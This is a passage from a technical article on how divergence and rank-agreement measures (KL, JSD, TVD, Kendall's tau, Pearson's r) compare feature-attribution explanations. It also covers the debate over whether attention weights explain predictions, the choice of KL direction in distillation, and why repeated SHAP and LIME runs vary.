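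*On the Chi square and higher-order Chi distances for approximating f-divergences* (2013) extends the expansion to a family of divergences based on the ratio pᵢ/qᵢ. For JSD, the expansion gives ⅛ Σdᵢ²/pᵢ, so for small shifts JSD is about a quarter of KL and divides its weight between head and tail in the same way. TVD also belongs to the family, but the expansion fails for it because its function has a kink where the two lists are equal. TVD gives shifts of equal size the same weight in the head and the tail.

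The approximation is close to the exact KL for the head swap (0.0292 against 0.0288) but too high for the tail reversal (0.222 against 0.156), because G grows fivefold and the shift is no longer small. G alone contributes 0.16 of the 0.222.

If features change by equal percentages instead of equal amounts, the result is different. Let each feature change by a fraction r, so that dᵢ = r·pᵢ. Its contribution to KL is then ½r²pᵢ and its contribution to the squared L2 is r²pᵢ², both of which are larger in the head. The table compares the contributions of two features with values of 0.40 and 0.02:

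| Measure | Both shift by 0.01 | Both shift by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 | Equal | Head feature counts 400 times as much |
| TVD | Equal | Head feature counts 20 times as much |
| KL and JSD | Tail feature counts 20 times as much | Head feature counts 20 times as much |

Whether KL is "head-weighted" (dominated by the largest attributions) depends on how the attributions change. An attacker who can shift any attribution by up to 0.01 increases KL most by shifting the smallest ones. Noise that changes every attribution by about 10% affects KL mostly through the largest ones.

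Li and colleagues argue against TVD with an example in which three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.52, 0.43 and 0.05. Moving 0.05 from the third token to the second leaves the most likely token in place, whereas moving 0.05 from the first to the second makes the second the most likely. TVD is 0.05 in both cases, so it doesn't show which move changes the output. But the example counts even more strongly against JSD, which is 0.018 for the move that keeps the most likely token and 0.0013 for the one that changes it. L2, like TVD, is the same for both. Their experiments are better evidence for JSD, which gave a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than the other measures they tried.

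The expansion also helps set a reference level when researchers estimate probabilities by counting samples. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (2026), a study of credit risk monitoring, uses the expansion to show that KL between two samples from the same distribution behaves like half a chi-squared statistic. For two samples of 1,000 draws each from the original example list, this gives an average KL of about 0.006, a fifth of the value for the head swap, even though both samples come from the same distribution.

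### The example lists on all measures

The table combines these results with the rank scores.

| Measure | Head swap | Tail reversal | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau (similarity) | 0.905 | 0.048 | Tail reversal |
| Spearman's rho (similarity) | 0.964 | 0.286 | Tail reversal |
| Footrule (distance) | 2 | 12 | Tail reversal |
| Top-1 overlap (similarity) | 0 | 1 | Head swap |
| Top-2 overlap (similarity) | 1 | 1 | Tied |
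| Top-3 overlap (similarity) | 1 | 0.67 | Tail reversal |
| RBO, p = 0.5 (similarity) | 0.500 | 0.912 | Head swap |
| RBO, p = 0.9 (similarity) | 0.900 | 0.900 | Nearly tied |
| RBO, p = 0.95 (similarity) | 0.950 | 0.941 | Tail reversal |
| L2 (distance) | 0.141 | 0.126 | Head swap |
| Cosine (similarity) | 0.963 | 0.971 | Head swap |
| Pearson (similarity) | 0.923 | 0.938 | Head swap |
| TVD (distance) | 0.10 | 0.12 | Tail reversal |
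| KL from the original (distance) | 0.029 | 0.156 | Tail reversal |
| JSD (distance) | 0.007 | 0.036 | Tail reversal |
| Wasserstein, pixels in a row (distance) | 0.10 | 0.40 | Tail reversal |

Whether a measure compares ranks or magnitudes does not determine which change it treats as larger. The tail reversal is the larger change under both Kendall's tau and KL, while L2 and RBO at p = 0.5 give the opposite order. Replacing tau with KL or JSD to reduce sensitivity to the tail would therefore achieve little.

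The tail reversal is more than five times as large as the head swap under KL, but the head swap is only 12% larger under L2. If A and B had values of 0.39 and 0.31 instead of 0.40 and 0.30, swapping them would give an L2 of 0.113, and the tail reversal would be the larger change under L2 too. L2 and TVD disagree for the original values only because squaring gives two shifts of 0.10 more weight than four smaller ones.

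### How preparation changes a divergence

Attributions can be negative and rarely add up to 1, so researchers have to convert them into a probability distribution before calculating a divergence. They can take absolute values or set negative values to zero, then divide by the sum. They can also use the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each value and divides each result by the total.

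When −0.9 becomes 0.9 in the earlier list of attributions 0.1, −0.9, 0.3 and −0.2, L2 is 1.8 and cosine similarity is −0.71, both of which indicate a large change. KL depends on the conversion:

| Conversion | KL from the original | KL from the changed list |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 0 | 0 |
| Negative values set to zero | 1.18 | Infinite |
| Softmax | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Dividing by the sum also means that a change in one feature's attribution changes every other feature's share. If A's raw attribution in the example list rises from 0.40 to 0.80, the total becomes 1.4, and every other feature's share drops by 29% even though its raw attribution has not changed.

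*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) notes that KL is infinite if the second distribution has a zero where the first does not. The usual remedy is to replace zeros with a small constant, but the result then depends on that constant. Suppose an explanation drops feature G and gives its 0.02 to A. KL from the original is 0.04 if 0.001 replaces the zero, 0.18 with one millionth, and 0.62 with 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the gap between 1 and the next larger double-precision number. With 0.001, dropping G, the least important feature, counts as a smaller change than the tail reversal, but with one millionth it counts as a larger one. JSD needs no constant and gives 0.007, about the same as for the head swap.

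Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, measured this effect on maps that predict where people look in photographs. Like image attributions, these maps have one value per pixel, though they are not explanations. The researchers compared them with the recorded eye movements of 39 people on 300 images, and used 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ as the constant in KL. When they set a random quarter of the above-average pixels in the true map to zero, Pearson correlation fell only from 1 to 0.85, but KL rose from 0 to 2.55, which is worse than the 2.09 for a map with the same value everywhere.

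This sensitivity to zeros reverses some of their comparisons. The table shows four simple predictions:

| Prediction | Pearson (higher is better) | Wasserstein (lower is better) | KL (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's eye movements | 0.53 | 3.48 | 6.19 |
| A blob in the centre of the image | 0.38 | 3.72 | 1.24 |
| The true map of another image | 0.20 | 4.59 | 6.12 |
| The same value everywhere | 0.00 | 6.35 | 2.09 |

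One person's eye movements predict other people's best on Pearson and Wasserstein but worst on KL, because one person leaves much of the image unviewed. Bylinskii and colleagues point out that using a larger constant in KL, or smoothing the maps first, can reduce such disagreements. The reversal therefore depends on both KL and how zeros are handled.

### Softmax temperature

Language models produce a score, or logit, for each token and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Many systems first divide the logits by a temperature τ. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 concentrates it on the most likely tokens. If the seven example values are the probabilities of seven tokens at τ = 1, KL changes as follows:

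| Temperature | Head swap | Tail reversal | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.148 | 0.138 | Head swap |
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.156 | Tail reversal |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.072 | Tail reversal |

The logits are the same in every row, so temperature alone decides which change is larger.

In *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, Luong and Chen (2026) show that as the temperature τ rises, the gradients of both directions of KL approach the difference between the two sets of logits, divided by the number of tokens and by τ². At high temperatures, KL therefore behaves like the squared L2 distance between logits. Logits differ by the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so a rare token whose probability changes fivefold counts far more than a common one whose probability changes by a third.

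The same result explains why applying a softmax to attributions can have the opposite effect. The attributions serve as the logits, and because they lie between 0.02 and 0.40, the output is almost flat, ranging from 12.5% to 18.3%. KL then behaves like the squared L2 distance between attributions. It is 0.0017 for the head swap and 0.0010 for the tail reversal. When the same attributions are divided by their sum instead, KL is larger for the tail reversal.

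### Forward and reverse KL on a long tail

The direction of KL matters most when a distribution has a long tail, as next-token distributions usually do. Here, forward KL, KL(p‖q), uses the original distribution p as weights, and reverse KL, KL(q‖p), uses the new distribution q. Suppose a model gives 90% of the probability to a few likely tokens and spreads the other 10% over a tail of thousands of unlikely ones. One change to the input shrinks the tail's total to 0.1%, and another raises it to 30%. Both changes keep the proportions among the likely tokens and among the unlikely tokens the same.

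| Measure | Tail shrinks to 0.1% | Tail grows to 30% | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.367 | 0.116 | Shrinking |
| Reverse KL | 0.100 | 0.154 | Growing |
| JSD | 0.033 | 0.032 | Nearly tied |
| TVD | 0.099 | 0.200 | Growing |

Forward KL is high when q gives very little probability to tokens that are fairly likely under p, while reverse KL is high when q gives substantial probability to tokens that are rare under p. If a study removes part of an input or network and reports only "KL", readers can't tell which of the two it measured.

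Much of the research on this difference concerns distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the next-token probabilities of a larger "teacher". Here p is the teacher's distribution and q is the student's. Researchers disagree about which direction fits the tail better. Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, argue that forward KL forces the student to match the entire tail, while reverse KL concentrates on the dominant tokens. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, report instead that early in training, forward KL fits the head first and reverse KL fits the tail first.

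Both papers derive the same gradients, which determine how strongly training adjusts the logit of token j:

forward: qⱼ − pⱼ

reverse: qⱼ × (ln(qⱼ/pⱼ) − KL(q‖p)).

Reverse KL corrects the tail strongly where the student's probabilities are too high and hardly at all where they are too low. For example, suppose the teacher gives a tail token a probability of 0.0001 and the overall reverse KL is 0.5. If the student gives this token 0.01, the forward gradient is 0.0099 and the reverse gradient is 0.041, about four times as large. If the student gives it 0.000001, the forward gradient is about 19 times as large as the reverse one. Each paper's description can therefore be right, depending on the student's starting point.

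Luong and colleagues also split reverse KL exactly into two terms. The first compares how the student and teacher divide probability between a chosen target token and all the others. The second compares their distributions among the remaining tokens, multiplied by 1 − q, where q is the student's probability for the target. If the student gives the target 99%, any mismatch among the remaining tokens counts for only 1% of its full value. The student can lower its reverse KL by becoming more confident in the target, without learning the distribution among the remaining tokens. In their experiments, students trained with reverse KL had an average confidence of 0.91, compared with 0.75 for forward KL.

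Forward KL splits in the same way, with the teacher's probability in place of the student's. *Don't Ignore the Tail* therefore describes standard distillation as mainly rewarding the student for matching the teacher's most confident guesses. KL still gives more weight to each unit of probability shifted in the tail, but a confident model has very little probability there to shift.

Temperature can also change which direction of KL scores higher. Luong and Chen trained a small GPT-2 model with each direction and scored its answers by their overlap with reference answers. At a temperature of 1, reverse KL scored 23.21 and forward KL scored 19.70. After they tuned the temperature for each direction, forward KL scored 25.53 and reverse KL scored 23.70. The order also reversed for a larger student model, OPT-1.3B, but the margins were much smaller. Reverse KL led by 0.17 points before tuning,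 and forward KL led by 0.45 points after it.

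## Attention weights as explanations, and agreement between methods

Many language models contain an attention mechanism, which gives each word of the input a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the model bases its output on the weighted average of its internal representations of the words. Researchers often show the weights as a heat map over the text, which encourages readers to treat the highlighted words as the reasons for the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argue that if attention explains predictions, the weights should correlate with other measures of word importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

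"Attention is not Explanation" argues that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of feature importance, and different weights should change the prediction. Neither was true of a film review that the paper's model classified as negative. The attention weights were highest on the word "waste", but their Kendall's tau with a gradient-based attribution was only 0.29. Another set of weights, highest on "was", gave the same output of 0.01.

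### Attention compared with gradients

Jain and Wallace mainly studied the BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions, so that its representation of each word also reflects the words around it. For comparison, they trained a simpler model with averaged embeddings, in which each word's representation depends on that word alone. They calculated two attributions for each text. One was the gradient, and the other was a leave-one-out score, the total variation distance (TVD) between the model's outputs with and without the word. They then calculated tau between the attention weights and each attribution. These are some of the averages:

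| Dataset | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Averaged embeddings, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, class 0 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| SST film review sentences, class 0 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Diabetes (hospital discharge summaries), class 0 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 20 Newsgroups, class 0 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| bAbI question answering, task 2 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |

A revised version of the paper gives somewhat different figures, such as 0.37 and 0.65 for the gradient on IMDB, but the pattern is the same.

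The high scores for averaged embeddings arise partly because Jain and Wallace hold the attention weights fixed when they calculate gradients. In this simpler model, each word's gradient is then its attention weight multiplied by the effect of its representation on the output. In the BiLSTM, changing one word also alters the representations of the others, so the attention weight is no longer a simple factor of the gradient.

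### Tail noise in tau

In the revised version of their paper, Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise to tau and lower it artificially. They doubt that noise explains the low values, because it should also have lowered two other correlations that were higher. Gradients and leave-one-out scores correlate more strongly with each other than with the BiLSTM's attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. Attention also correlates much more strongly with leave-one-out scores in the model with averaged embeddings than in the BiLSTM.

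These arguments count against the idea that every method orders the unimportant words at random, but attention in the BiLSTM could still pick the same top words as gradients and leave-one-out scores and order the rest differently. Gradients and leave-one-out scores both track how the output responds to a word, so they can agree with each other on the order of unimportant words.

On long texts, Kendall's tau cannot show whether attention and gradients agree on the most important words. An average IMDB review has 179 words, and only 880 of its 15,931 word pairs include one of the top five. If the two methods agreed perfectly on the top five and ordered the rest at random, tau would average 0.06. The observed 0.44 therefore reflects considerable agreement among the remaining words and gives almost no information about the top five. Texts in 20 Newsgroups average 115 words, for which the same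 calculation gives 0.09. The observed 0.07, one of the lowest scores in the study, is thus compatible with perfect agreement on the top five. Jain and Wallace leave open the possibility that agreement is strong only for the top features, but point out that measuring this requires choosing how many to count.

Results on other measures suggest that the methods don't closely agree on the top features either. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared attention with five newer attribution methods and found weak correlations throughout, with similar results for Spearman's and Pearson's correlations. Pearson correlation depends heavily on the largest values, so strong agreement on the top words should have raised it.

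A higher score on one measure than on another does not necessarily mean more agreement. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) compares attention weights with gradient-based attributions for 10,000 test images. Most images scored about 0.05 on tau and more than 0.7 on cosine similarity. But two unrelated lists of numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 have an average cosine similarity of about 0.75, so both scores are compatible with no relationship. The paper also interprets both as weak consistency.

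### Different attention, same output

For the second test, Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts, the output barely changed, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. They then searched for the weights with the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) from the originals that still kept the output nearly the same, within a total variation distance of 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the search found weights with a JSD close to the maximum of 0.69. The main exception was the positive class of the Diabetes dataset, probably because a few words are strong evidence of the disease.

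Replacing JSD with TVD would not overturn this finding. JSD is never more than 0.69 times the TVD, so a JSD of 0.6 means that at least 87% of the attention has moved to other words. L2 could give a different impression on long texts. The Diabetes texts average 1,858 words. If a model spread its attention evenly over one half of a text of that length and then moved it all to the other half, JSD would be at its maximum but L2 would be only 0.05.

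The output measure matters more. Under TVD, a change in the predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.51 counts the same as a change from 0.999 to 0.989. But the second change cuts the odds from 999 to about 90, and its KL divergence is about 38 times as large. A TVD limit of 0.01 therefore permits large changes in the log-odds when a model is very confident. A limit on KL or on the log-odds would rule out some of the alternative weights, though Jain and Wallace did not test how many.

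### Retrained models and a jointly trained adversary

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but dispute the second test. They object that Jain and Wallace changed the weights directly and separately for each text, whereas a real model computes them with a component trained together with the rest. They add that many sets of weights can produce the same output when a classifier reduces 179 word representations to a single number, and that finding a second explanation does not make the first one wrong.

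Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between two sets of attention weights means little without knowing how much attention varies between ordinary models. To get a reference level, they retrained the BiLSTM from eight random seeds and measured the JSD between each new model's attention and the original's. For the negative class of Diabetes, the retrained models already differed widely, which makes the large distances in Jain and Wallace's search, which used the same measure, less impressive. For SST, retraining changed attention surprisingly little, so the distances there remain unusual.

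Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's outputs while attending to different words. Its training minimizes

TVD(outputs) − λ × KL(adversary's attention ‖ original attention),

where a larger λ puts more pressure on attention to differ. This is reverse KL, so it pushes attention towards words that the original almost ignores. The table shows the best-performing adversaries with an average JSD above 0.4. The last column gives the TVD of a model trained only to imitate the outputs (λ = 0).

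| Dataset | JSD of attention | TVD of outputs | TVD with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| Anemia | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| SST | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| IMDB | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.011 |

Attention weights can therefore change a lot with little change in the model's predictions, which partly supports Jain and Wallace. Larger changes in attention come with larger changes in predictions. The IMDB adversary, for example, reached a JSD of 0.691 only with a TVD of 0.038. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is easy to manipulate on most of these datasets, but that changing the weights separately for each text makes it look considerably easier than it is.

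Their last test doesn't require measuring the distance between explanations. They gave fixed attention weights to a simple model that processes each word without its context, trained the rest of that model, and measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
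| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights improved on equal weights on every dataset, though they raised F1 by only 0.012 on SST. The adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on SST and IMDB, so they are a worse guide than the original weights to which words matter. They matched the original weights only on Anemia, where the adversary's attention stayed closer to the original's.

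### Attention and information about the output

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, trained the same kind of adversary and came to a more favourable conclusion about attention. They ranked the representations in each text by attention weight and grouped those of the same rank across texts. For each rank, they estimated the mutual information between the representations and the model's output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They then compared attention with mutual information using a version of tau weighted by attention, so that mismatches at the top of the ranking count most.

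For a BiLSTM with the type of attention that Jain and Wallace mainly used, this correlation averaged 0.92. Adversarial training lowered it by only 0.02 to 0.09 on seven datasets, although the JSD from the original attention ranged from 0.19 to 0.66. The correlation can fall much further, as it did when the researchers fixed the attention weights and retrained the rest of the model, which lowered it by more than 1 on four of eleven datasets.

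The small drop is consistent with the large JSD because they compare different things. JSD compares the adversary's attention with the original's on the same text, while the weighted tau compares the adversary's attention with the information in the representations it selects. A BiLSTM's representation of "was" can carry information from the nearby word "waste", so an adversary can attend to "was" and still use an informative representation. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's simple model, "was" carries no such context, which would explain why the adversary's weights were a poor guide there. Even with the BiLSTM, a reader who sees "was" highlighted would learn little about the prediction, and Wen and colleagues note that their analysis does not connect attention to the original input words.

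### Agreement between attribution methods

Jain and Wallace's first test assumes that a faithful explanation should agree with established attribution methods. But those methods may disagree with one another. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by the group behind *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, tested this with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP. DeepLIFT compares a network's internal activity on a given input with its activity on a reference input. The researchers applied all five to a BiLSTM and to DistilBERT, a small transformer, on five datasets.

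| Average tau | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Between attribution methods | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Between attention and attribution methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The averages leave out pairs of closely related algorithms, such as DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, which is based on DeepLIFT. For the BiLSTM, attention agrees least with the other explanations, as Jain and Wallace found. For DistilBERT, the attribution methods agree even less with one another than with attention, so low agreement would count against them as well as attention.

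Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement between methods is not a suitable test of faithfulness. A ranking of words captures only part of a model's behaviour, so several rankings may be equally faithful. For example, if two words together reveal a contradiction between two sentences, there may be no right answer about which word is more important.

In the 2022 paper, Neely and colleagues add an example in which the measure is misleading. The methods' heat maps for one film review sentence look similar, and nearly all highlight the word "technically", yet the average tau is 0.01. Neely and colleagues recommend testing several explanation methods and having people check whether the explanations make sense for the task, although this human check assesses plausibility rather than faithfulness.

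### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues based their six measures on what data scientists told them counts as disagreement. Four use only the top k features: feature agreement (another name for top-k overlap), rank agreement, sign agreement, which counts the shared features that have the same sign, and signed rank agreement. The other two, Spearman's rho and pairwise rank agreement, apply to any chosen set of features. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order, so without ties it equals (τ + 1)/2, where τ is Kendall's tau.

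The six scores start from very different chance levels. Krishna and colleagues used k = 5 on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending with seven features, and k = 11 on news texts, where 11 words are a quarter of the average length. The table gives the average score of two unrelated explanations with random signs:

| Measure | COMPAS (5 of 7 features) | News (11 of 44 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.71 | 0.25 |
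| Sign agreement | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Rank agreement | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Spearman's rho | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Krishna and colleagues observe that, on COMPAS, methods tend to score higher on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other measures. These two measures also have the highest chance levels. Feature agreement on COMPAS cannot fall below 0.6, because two sets of five features out of seven must share at least three.

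Chance levels also affect their conclusion that disagreement may worsen as the number of features increases. On the news texts, the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input had a feature agreement of 0.61, which is more than twice the chance level for those texts but would be below chance on COMPAS. They found less rank agreement on a credit dataset with 20 features than on COMPAS, and suggest that the larger number of possible rankings may be one reason. Spearman's rho does not have this problem, since its chance level is 0 for any number of features.

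The choice of features can matter as much as the measure. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when each feature was a region of the image. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the input, had a rank correlation of only 0.001 when each feature was a single pixel. The two scores come from different pairs of methods, so they don't isolate the effect of using pixels, but a pixel ranking clearly has a long tail of thousands of nearly irrelevant pixels.

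Practitioners have no standard way to resolve conflicts between explanation methods. Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had often encountered such conflicts. In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants relied on arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

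### Pearson's r instead of tau

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, argue that researchers should measure agreement with Pearson's r because tau reacts too strongly to tiny differences between unimportant words. They illustrate this with two explanations, A and B, of a positive sentence. The table adds explanation C, which swaps two of A's values.

| Word | A | B | C |
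|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| old | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Japanese | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| movie | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Rashomon | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| is | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| great | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

A and B both rank "great" first but put the other six words in opposite orders. Of the 21 word pairs, the six that include "great" are concordant and the other 15 are discordant, so tau is (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43. Pearson's r is 0.99 because "great" is so far from the mean in both lists that it almost entirely determines r.

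In explanation C, "Rashomon" replaces "great" as the main reason. C orders only three pairs differently from A, so tau between A and C is 0.71, while r is −0.13. B is therefore closer to A under r, but C is closer under tau. The order given by r is more sensible for someone who wants to know the main reason for the prediction.

But r can also be high when two explanations differ below the top word. If A gave "old" a value of 0.30 and B gave "movie" 0.30, with the other values unchanged, the second most important word would differ between the explanations, yet r would still be 0.89.

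### Converting between r and tau

Jukić and colleagues also compare the two measures on real explanations of a BiLSTM and DistilBERT. They find that r is consistently higher and consider it the better estimate of agreement. However, r and tau usually give different numbers for the same strength of relationship. For data from a two-variable normal distribution,

τ = (2/π) arcsin r.

*Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) calls this Greiner's relation, and *Testing for Changes in Kendall's Tau* (2012) extends it to all elliptical distributions with finite variance. An r of 0.64, for example, corresponds to a tau of 0.44. The table applies the formula to the BiLSTM results for two pairs of methods. SUBJ contains subjective and objective snippets about films, and TREC contains questions.

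| Dataset | DeepLIFT compared with | Reported r | Tau expected from r | Reported tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | Grad-SHAP | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| SUBJ | Integrated gradients | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| SST | Grad-SHAP | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| SST | Integrated gradients | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| TREC | Grad-SHAP | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| TREC | Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| IMDB | Grad-SHAP | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
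| IMDB | Integrated gradients | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

On SUBJ and SST, the difference in scale accounts for almost all of the gap between r and tau. On IMDB, r exceeds tau by 0.30 for the first pair, and scale accounts for 0.19 of that. The remaining 0.11 would be expected if the methods agreed more on the most important words than on the rest of a long review. TREC also has remainders of 0.08 and 0.06, but its texts are single questions, so length cannot be the only cause.

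The conversion is a rough guide, because attributions with a few large values and many small ones are far from normally distributed. The reported figures are also averages over many texts. If half the texts had an r of 0.3 and half had 0.9, the average expected tau would be 0.45, but converting the average r of 0.6 would give 0.41. The true remainders may therefore be somewhat larger than those in the table.

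The measure also affects which training method appears to improve agreement. Jukić and colleagues tested two. Conicity training pushes a model's representations of the words in a text apart, while tying keeps each representation close to the word's original embedding. For the BiLSTM, the average agreement over all pairs of attribution methods was:

| Dataset | Tau: standard, conicity, tying | r: standard, conicity, tying |
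|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.52, 0.48, 0.65 | 0.66, 0.70, 0.88 |
| SST | 0.50, 0.67, 0.68 | 0.65, 0.90, 0.86 |
| TREC | 0.37, 0.77, 0.68 | 0.52, 0.98, 0.93 |
| IMDB | 0.47, 0.52, 0.60 | 0.72, 0.64, 0.80 |

Conicity training lowers agreement on SUBJ under tau but raises it under r. On IMDB, the reverse happens. A difference in scale can't explain these reversals, because a formula that turns higher r into higher tau would preserve the order. Tying raises agreement on all four datasets under both measures, for DistilBERT as well. Methods also agree less on DistilBERT than on the BiLSTM under both measures. Without either kind of training, DistilBERT's average r is between 0.28 and 0.36.

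Results can differ more between experiments than between measures. For integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on a BiLSTM trained on IMDB, Neely and colleagues report a tau of 0.73, while Jukić and colleagues report 0.28. Both used the same measure, model type and software library, but different word embeddings and selections of test texts, among other things.

### When methods should disagree

Jukić and colleagues argue that a trained model has only one true ranking of features, so if methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) rejects this reasoning for methods that calculate different quantities. It counts disagreement as informative only if the methods treat absent features the same way and use the same baseline, path from baseline to input, and distribution of altered inputs.

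Two explanation methods can rank features in opposite orders and both be correct. If a model outputs 2a + 0.5b, the gradients are 2 for a and 0.5 for b, so a ranks first. At a = 1 and b = 10, multiplying the gradients by the input gives 2 and 5, so b ranks first, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings is −1. The gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each feature, while the products measure how much each feature contributes compared with zero. Integrated gradients also ranks b first when both baselines are zero, but ranks a first if the baseline for b is 9.

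The same division appears in Krishna and colleagues' results on COMPAS. The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and the gradient multiplied by the input consistently agreed with integrated gradients. Pairs with one method from each group disagreed on all six measures.

Comparing two methods that estimate the same quantity is a fairer test. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) includes two methods for estimating Shapley values for the columns of a relational database. Their rankings often matched perfectly, especially for the top columns, but differed on several tasks. Because both methods estimate the same values, these differences point to estimation error.

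The study also reports that most methods agree closely on regression tasks, and that their agreement grows as k increases. It uses a version of the footrule that gives all columns outside the top k the same average rank, and scales the result from 0 to 1. Part of the growth may come from the measure, because random rankings also score higher as k increases. With ten columns, and if the largest possible distance scores 0, two random rankings average 0.10 at k = 1, 0.27 at k = 3 and 0.42 at k = 5.

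Agreement cannot establish faithfulness either, because methods can share a mistake. Jukić and colleagues concede that testing by agreement assumes most methods are close to the truth, which they cannot verify. This assumption puts new methods at a disadvantage. *CID* (2025) introduces a method based on counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that change the prediction. The established methods' top four features overlapped more with one another than with the new method's. A test of agreement would rank the new method last, but the paper attributes the low overlap to the lack of a known correct answer and uses faithfulness metrics instead.

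Faithfulness metrics do not always agree with one another either. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that process documents, ranks explanation methods by several faithfulness metrics and calculates the Spearman correlations between the rankings. Five metrics correlated strongly with one another and a sixth correlated moderately with them (around 0.5 to 0.65), but two others showed no correlation with the rest.

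## Repeated runs of the same explanation method

Running SHAP or LIME twice on the same model and input can give different results because both methods estimate feature importance from random samples. Each SHAP run can draw new background rows to stand in for "absent" features, and often draws a new random selection of feature combinations. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) traces the instability of Kernel SHAP, a version that works with any model, to these randomly chosen combinations. LIME generates new random variants of the input on every run.

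More sampling reduces the variation between runs. In a test on census income prediction, *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) found that most of Kernel SHAP's error came from random variation rather than systematic error. But the amount of sampling needed for a stable ranking depends on how close the features' importance scores are.

### Why close features swap places

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, estimate how many samples per feature it takes to establish which of two features is more important:

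n = (z / gap)² × (σᵢ² + σⱼ²).

The gap is the difference between the two importances, σ is the standard deviation of a single sample, and z is 1.96 for a 5% error rate. If both standard deviations are 0.1, detecting a gap of 0.1 takes about 8 samples, a gap of 0.01 about 770, and a gap of 0.001 about 77,000. Goldwasser and Hooker applied their test to SHAP explanations of a neural network trained on German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, and could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

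The table shows two invented loan applicants, each explained twice:

| Feature | Applicant 1, run A | Applicant 1, run B | Applicant 2, run A | Applicant 2, run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.300 | 0.220 |
| Debt ratio | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Income | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Open loans | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Age | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
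| Dependants | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

For Applicant 1, the L2 distance between the runs is only 0.008, but the two top-three lists don't overlap. For Applicant 2, the L2 distance is nearly ten times as large, at 0.080, yet the ranking stays the same.

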